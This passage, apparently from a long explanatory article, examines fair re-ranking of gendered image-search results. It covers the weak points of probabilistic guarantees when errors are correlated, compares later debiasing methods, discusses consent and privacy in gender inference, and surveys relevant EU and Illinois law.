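Both papers prove that their methods will probably come close to the target. In the 2021 paper, the user picks a tolerance δ between 0 and 1. For a page of *n* images and *p* groups, the method exceeds the limits by at most

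*p* + 2 × δ × *n* images

with a probability of at least

1 − 4 × *p* × e^(−δ² × *n* / 3)

For 100 images and two groups, a tolerance of 0.4 gives a probability of 1 − 8 × e^(−5.33), or about 96%. The permitted violation is 2 + 2 × 0.4 × 100 = 82 images, so if the limit is 50 women, the guarantee allows up to 132, more than fit on the page. A smaller tolerance does not help, because at 0.1 the formula gives a probability below zero. Limiting the violation to about a tenth of the page with 95% certainty would require a page of around 6,100 images.

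The 2022 guarantee has the same weakness. For 25 results, two groups and 95% certainty, the formula allows the expected number from each group to exceed its limit many times over. In their tests, Mehrotra and Vishnoi replaced this slack with a value about 1,800 times smaller, chosen as a rule of thumb, which the proof does not cover.

They also prove that when every image has a 50% chance of either gender, the most uncertain case, no method can guarantee with 95% certainty that a page of 25 will have 15 or fewer images of each gender. Better labels can remove this uncertainty.

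The guarantees are weak partly because they have to hold for every set of probabilities. If the probabilities are right and the errors are independent, ordinary statistics gives a much narrower range. On a page of 100 results with an expected count of 50 women, the true number of women will be between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time. For the first ten results, with an expected count of five, it can easily be anywhere from two to eight. Ghosh and colleagues object that methods of this kind are fair only on average over many rankings, which is a strong objection for the top ten results but a fairly weak one for a page of 100.

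Chance alone should therefore give a risk difference of at least 0.92 on a page of 100. The image test reached only 0.86, so something besides chance must have lowered it. Inaccurate probabilities are one likely cause.

### Errors that go together

Both guarantees assume that, given the probabilities, the genders of the people in different images are independent. Search results often violate this assumption. The same photo can appear on several websites, and a stock agency may offer ten pictures of the same welder in the same mask. A classifier that mislabels one of those ten pictures will probably mislabel the rest.

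Even a weak link between images matters on a long page. If every image has a 50% chance of showing a woman and any two images have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of women is

√(*n* × 0.25 × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

If each of 100 images has a 50% chance of showing a woman and the images are independent, the number showing women has a standard deviation of 5. With a correlation of only 0.05 between each pair of images, the standard deviation rises to 12.2, and the 95% range widens from 40–60 to about 26–74.

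Images returned for the same query can have correlated errors. In the earlier example of nurses and plumbers, a probability of 50% was right on average over both queries, but on a page for "plumber" nearly all the errors would go in the same direction. The image tests were not a good check for this problem because their pages mixed 41 occupations. Only about one pair of images in 40 on such a page comes from the same occupation, so errors shared within an occupation have little effect on the total.

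Mehrotra and Vishnoi acknowledge that their guarantees may fail if errors are not independent, and they recommend testing the method on data from the intended application. For image search, this means re-ranking the results for individual queries and having people label the resulting pages. Removing duplicate photos and calibrating the scores for each query should also reduce the problem.

### Later methods

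Hard labels did better in a later test on single queries. In *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) use CLIP to score how well each image matches a query, and divide the images into men, women and those without a clear gender. Their program repeatedly pairs the highest-scoring remaining image of a man with that of a woman. If the pair's average score is higher than the score of the best remaining image without a clear gender, the program adds the pair to the page. Otherwise it adds the image without a clear gender.

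They compared this pairing method with the 2021 expected-count method on the whole Occupations dataset, retrieving 100 images for each query. The gap in the table is the average difference between the number of women and the number of men on the page, according to human labels. The last column gives the share of the images from Google's results for an occupation that the method retrieved.

| Method | Gap per 100 results | Occupation's images found |
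|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a rule | 35.7 | 46.2% |
| Expected count | 26.2 | 44.2% |
| Pairing, labels from a trained classifier | 11.7 | 42.1% |
| Pairing, labels from the words "man" and "woman" | 11.5 | 42.1% |
| Pairing, labels from adding "male" or "female" to the query | 4.4 | 42.5% |
| Pairing, human labels | 0 | 42.4% |

Kong and colleagues give two reasons why the expected-count method did poorly. The images for an occupation all come from the same biased Google search, so their errors are not independent, and the probabilities come from a gender classifier trained on other kinds of images. The second reason limits what the comparison can show. Mehrotra and Celis calibrated their scores on human labels for the same images they tested, but Kong and colleagues do not describe doing this. Their test is good evidence against using raw scores as probabilities, but it does not settle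 whether pairing would beat the expected-count method with properly calibrated scores.

The best labels came from comparing each image with phrases such as "male plumber" and "female plumber", perhaps because this takes the query into account. Balancing the page lowered the figure in the third column by about four percentage points even with human labels, so the loss comes from balancing rather than from labelling errors.

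Pairing is still a hard-label method, so the backfire formula applies to it. It works well if the false discovery rates for women and men are similar among the images it selects. An engineer can check this by having people label a few hundred of those images. If the rates differ by more than about ten percentage points, it is worth calibrating the scores for each query and using expected counts. The classifier used for re-ranking should not also be used to measure the improvement. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023), for example, re-ranks the results for ten occupations with a score that combines relevance and fairness. It appears to rely on automatic gender labels for both re-ranking and measurement, so it would not detect pages that are balanced only according to those labels.

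Balancing women and men can also hide an imbalance within each group. A page with 50 women and 50 men, half of them darker-skinned, may have no darker-skinned women at all. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, measure the largest gap over a whole collection of groups:

largest gap = maximum over groups of |average on the page − average in the reference population|

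Each image is assigned a number, such as 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and the average is taken over these numbers. The algorithm finds the group with the largest gap, adds a rule for it, solves the selection problem again and repeats. This avoids listing every combination of attributes in advance. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, far more than the images on a page. On the Occupations dataset and three collections of face photos, the method gave a better trade-off between relevance and representation than the alternatives. But it does not correct labelling errors. If a classifier decides who belongs to a group, the largest gap is calculated from the classifier's labels, including any that are wrong.

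*Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) uses uncertainty about relevance rather than about group membership. If two images are so close in relevance that the search engine cannot reliably rank one above the other, swapping them to improve the balance barely reduces the relevance of the results.

Search results can also be re-ranked without group labels. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) adds randomness to a ranking, so that items near the top sometimes change places with items further down. In tests with noisy constraints, this did well compared with DetConstSort, LinkedIn's program. Randomness can help a group that the original order ranks low, but it cannot produce equal numbers from an unequal pool. If 10% of the images for "plumber" show women, a completely random order will have about one woman in the first ten results.

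## Deciding whether to infer gender at all

Even a perfectly accurate gender classifier labels people who never agreed to be labelled. Whether to use one depends on how useful the labels would be, what happens to them afterwards and whether another method could serve the same purpose.

### What goes unmeasured without labels

The main argument for inferring gender is that people cannot correct a disparity they have not measured. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on software bias or on the rules for using demographic data, for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Nearly all described the lack of such data as a serious obstacle. Their companies often knew users' gender and age but rarely their race, so most did not test their products for racial bias.

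In one healthcare organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language information about sepsis. They would have missed this if they had deleted the language field to avoid discrimination.

The argument for inferring gender is weaker in image search than in hospitals or banks, because anyone can count the women on a page of pictures, whereas loan applicants cannot see each other's results. A classifier is needed only for collections too large to count by hand and for re-ranking results by gender.

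Measurement also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Some interviewees described a fear of lawsuits if their companies found discrimination and had no plan to fix it. Andrus and colleagues recommend that an organisation first set a clear goal and give a team the power to pursue it. They do not conclude that companies should simply collect more data.

### Consent, reuse and misgendering

People in search results may have agreed to appear on an employer's website or in a stock photo, but that is not consent to have software label their gender. Andrus and colleagues' interviewees generally regarded gender as less sensitive than race. One said their organisation would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent, and another, who worked in recruitment, could not see why anyone would infer demographic data at all.

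Others suggested that an estimate for a whole group, such as the percentage of women in a dataset, might avoid some of the problems with consent and dignity. But a program that produces this estimate still scores each face along the way. How far the objections apply depends largely on what the researcher keeps:

| Objection | Published total | Temporary probability | Permanent tag on an image |
|---|---|---|---|
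| No consent | Applies while the program runs | Applies each time the program runs | Applies as long as the tag exists |
| Reuse | Hardly applies to large groups | Applies if a log or cache keeps the score | Applies fully |
| Misgendering | Shifts the total slightly | Can change where a photo appears | Anyone with the file can see the wrong label |

Reporting totals instead of individual labels protects people only if the group is large. If a query returns one clear photo, "100% women" labels the person in it.

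The most serious objection to permanent tags is that they can be reused. A social network might label its profile photos for a fairness audit, keep the labels, and later compare them with the gender that users have stated. At the error rates Scheuerman and colleagues measured, and if six users per thousand are trans, about 22 users per thousand would have a mismatch. About 6% of those would be trans, ten times their share of all users. A list of the mismatches would not reliably identify trans people, but it could still expose some of them to harassment, along with many other users whom the classifier had mislabelled.

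Human labels can cause similar problems. The Occupations dataset attaches a gender to individual images, and several research teams have reused it to test re-ranking methods. Replacing the classifier with human labellers does not give the people pictured any say in how they are labelled.

Auditors can reduce the risk by publishing counts for each query and range of scores instead of labels for each image. Other researchers could then check the calibration and the totals, but they could not test a new re-ranking method, which needs labels for individual images. A separate team could hold the labels for that purpose. At some US lenders, compliance staff already test models this way using inferred race, and the engineers never see the data. However, the engineers then learn less about what their models get wrong.

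A promise to use the labels only for fairness may not be enough. A few of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees doubted their own companies would protect such data from other uses. If an audit needs only a total, the safest course is to delete the individual labels once other people have checked the count.

### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon decided

In 2020 Google removed "man" and "woman" from the labels its Cloud Vision service gives images and replaced them with neutral ones such as "person". According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, Google's reason was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". This is a good reason not to claim to know someone's gender identity, but perceived gender depends on appearance, and Google has used it to check whether its face detector works equally well for women and men. As of August 2026,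 the latest entry in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* was from December 2024 and concerned the explicit-image filter, so Google had not used the notes to announce a return of the labels since then.

Microsoft explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it was retiring gender inference from its Face service because customers could use predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. It stopped offering the feature to new customers on 21 June 2022. Existing customers could keep using it for up to a year, according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition tech in push for ‘responsible AI’*, so the retirement should have been complete by mid-2023. Microsoft also retired predictions of facial hair, hair and make-up, so customers could not switch to labelling those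 features instead.

Amazon still offered gender labels in September 2026, when AWS's *FaceDetail*, part of the technical documentation for Rekognition, listed gender among the attributes that customers can request. AWS's *Gender* warns customers not to use the prediction to determine someone's gender identity, and gives the example of a male actor labelled female because of a wig and earrings. It recommends using the labels for overall statistics that do not identify specific users.

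An audit of image search fits this recommendation. Amazon's own example, the percentage of female users on a social media platform, fits less well because it is a claim about the users themselves, and the platform could ask them. The service returns a label and a confidence score for every face, not just a total, so customers have to enforce the limit.

A company that withdraws its gender classifier makes misuse harder for customers who cannot run their own model. But free models remain available, and some are much less accurate. An auditor who switched from a good commercial service to DeepFace could mislabel half of the women.

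### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act has rules for biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on biometric data such as facial images. The Act's *Recital 16*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists sex as one such category, but the Act's strictest rules do not cover gender.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover sorting people by physical traits such as skin colour, so skin-tone labels are legally safer for auditors than race labels. An auditor in the EU who uses DeepFace should leave its race option off.

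The ban also has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for instance to check that training data represents different groups. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation* gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. An auditor who has copied photos from the web cannot assume they count as lawfully acquired.

A second set of rules imposes detailed requirements on the makers of "high-risk" systems. The list of these systems includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", which could be read to include gender because sex is a protected characteristic in EU discrimination law. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) link the phrase to the sensitive categories in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and gender is not one of those. The Commission's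 *Biometrics* accordingly treats a system that infers customers' gender for personalised advertising as outside the high-risk rules. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind a court. A system can also be high-risk because of its purpose. The list includes AI used in employment, which might cover a program that ranks freelancers by their profile photos.

The third rule, a duty to inform people, has no exception for gender. According to the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, organisations that use biometric categorisation must tell the people they categorise. A shop with a camera can put up a sign, but a search engine usually has no way to contact the people in its results. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are inseparable from another service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Re-ranking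 probably doesn't qualify for this exclusion, because a search engine can work without it. It is unclear how the duty applies to people who appear only in old photos.

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover gender classifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring the listed characteristics | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 | Probably |
| High-risk rules for biometric categorisation | 2 December 2027 | No, according to the Commission's draft |

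Amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, according to the National Law Review. The duty to inform people, however, kept its original date, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The amendments also make it easier to check for racial bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias, though only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. This permission previously covered only the makers of high-risk systems, and now extends to companies that make or use other AI systems. A researcher auditing somebody else's search engine may need a different legal basis.

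The GDPR applies separately from the AI Act. Under the GDPR, data about a face counts as biometric only if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. The AI Act has no such condition, so a gender classifier can process biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. A recognisable photo is still personal data under the GDPR, so an auditor needs a legal basis for using it, should keep no more than the audit requires, and must in principle inform the people pictured unless this would take disproportionate effort.

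### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private organisations to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Act excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier, but several courts have allowed claims about face scans that companies made from photographs.

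Whether a gender classifier makes such a scan depends partly on what it computes. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected a claim about numerical "face signatures" because the signatures could not identify anyone. The decision favours a program that outputs only a gender, but it does not bind Illinois courts.

The intermediate numbers a network computes may be a bigger legal risk than the gender label. The VGG-16 network in the running example turns each face into 4,096 numbers before it calculates a score. Anyone who stores these numbers might be able to match different photos of the same person, so an auditor in Illinois or the EU should avoid saving them.

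### Counting without a classifier

The alternatives to a classifier measure different things:

| Method | What it records | Main cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on a sample | Perceived gender | Payment for each answer | Too slow for re-ranking new results |
| Self-description | Self-identified gender | Contacting people and earning their trust | Many people don't answer |
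| Captions | What the publisher wrote | Very little | Many captions don't mention gender |
| Small reference set | Nothing | Choosing the set and losing some relevance | Cannot measure the share of women |

Human labels on a sample are the best choice for most audits. The studies described earlier paid between one cent and about 38 cents per answer. At those rates, collecting three answers for each of 500 images would cost between $15 and about $560, and doing the same for all 9,600 images in the Occupations dataset between $288 and about $10,800. The lowest rate is hard to justify because a worker who takes five seconds per image earns $7.20 an hour.

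Self-description is the right method for claims about people's own gender, but it works only if the organisation can reach them. A stock agency could ask models when they sign a release form, but a search engine cannot ask the strangers in its results. Even platforms that can ask their users directly have trouble. One person interviewed by Andrus and colleagues worked on making search results more diverse at a social media company. When the team asked users whether they would share more demographic data, most said no, partly because they worried about what the company would then hide from them.

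As with undetected faces, missing answers can leave the share of women very uncertain. If 30% of people state their gender and 40% of those are women, the overall share could be anywhere from 12% to 82%. The answers can also be ambiguous. On one platform, "unknown" covered both users who had declined to state their gender and those who had never filled in the field.

Self-described gender cannot replace perceived gender when the question is how viewers react. One interviewee described a company that wanted to know whether users treated each other differently by race. The relevant information was the race that users perceived, but guessing it for everyone could have provoked a backlash.

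Captions take little work to collect because they already exist. Words such as "she" or "businessman" may reflect what the person told the publisher, or only the publisher's guess. Publishers may also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job, as in "female plumber". An auditor who counted only captions with gendered words would then overestimate the share of women among plumbers. The auditor could measure this error by labelling a sample of images with and without such words.

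### Diversifying results with a small reference set

Celis and Keswani developed a way to diversify search results without labelling the images. An engineer first chooses a reference set of 8 to 25 pictures, half of women and half of men, with a range of skin tones if needed. The method uses the same set for every query.

The program then calculates two distances for each image in the collection: how far it is from the query, and how far it is from each reference picture. A smaller number means a closer match. To compare images, the program has a neural network convert each one into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. It combines the two distances as follows:

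combined distance = (1 − α) × distance from query + α × distance from reference picture

The weight α controls how much the reference set matters, and Celis and Keswani used 0.5. For each reference picture in turn, the program adds the image with the smallest combined distance to the page, skipping duplicates, and repeats this until the page is full. Here is an invented example with one reference picture of a woman, one of a man, and room for two results:

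| Image | Distance from query | Distance from woman | Distance from man | Combined, woman | Combined, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The page would show A and B if results were ranked by the query alone. With the reference set, it shows C and A. D looks most like the reference woman but matches the query poorly.

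The method works only if the network's numbers reflect gender more than background or pose, so the reference pictures should resemble the search results and differ from each other mainly in the people they show. A second version also favours images unlike those already on the page, which makes it much slower. Its formula rewards similarity to any reference picture, so it does not by itself ensure equal numbers of women and men.

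Celis and Keswani tested both versions on the Occupations dataset, with 50 results for each occupation. The table gives the share of images that are counter-stereotypical, such as those of female plumbers or male secretaries, and the share that show darker-skinned people. The last column shows how closely the results resemble a few sample pictures of the occupation, where higher is better.

| Method | Counter-stereotypical | Darker-skinned | Match with occupation |
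|---|---|---|---|
| Google's results | 30% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Query only | 35% | 13% | 0.47 |
| Equal numbers by classifier label | 36% | 14% | 0.47 |
| Reference set, first version | 45% | 17% | 0.38 |
| Reference set, second version | 45% | 15% | 0.39 |
| Reference set, ignoring the query | 48% | 15% | 0.30 |

Both versions gave more balanced pages than the gender classifier, which was wrong for 30% of the images. Relevance fell from 0.48 to 0.38, more than half of the way to the 0.30 scored by results chosen without regard to the query. Celis and Keswani consider this loss modest. They report results from the best of four reference sets, so a new user should expect slightly worse results.

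The 45% average for Google's results combines jobs with very different shares of women. Pages from the first version averaged 35% women, and 52 of the 96 occupations employ mostly men. If both averages count only images with a gender label, the first version raised women's share from about 27% to about 32% for mostly male jobs and lowered it from about 66% to about 39% for mostly female ones. Most of the change therefore came from adding men to the results for mostly female jobs, where men became the majority. For someone who wants to show more women as plumbers or chief executives, an increase of about five percentage points is a small gain for the relevance lost.

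A good classifier can balance the results better than a reference set. On the celebrity photos in CelebA, where the gender classifier was right 95% of the time, using its labels to select equal numbers of each gender gave 50% counter-stereotypical images, compared with 23% for the reference set. However, more of the reference set's images matched the query (88% compared with 80%).

The reference set greatly reduces the problem of consent but does not remove it. An engineer needs gender labels for only about two dozen people, and could ask each of them for permission and how they describe their own gender. The program still compares everyone else's photo with pictures of women and men, and if it recorded the closest reference picture for each image, that record would be a rough gender tag. Celis and Keswani want the communities affected to help choose the set and outsiders to be able to inspect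 it. They also recommend asking people, instead of a gender classifier, to judge whether the resulting pages are more balanced.
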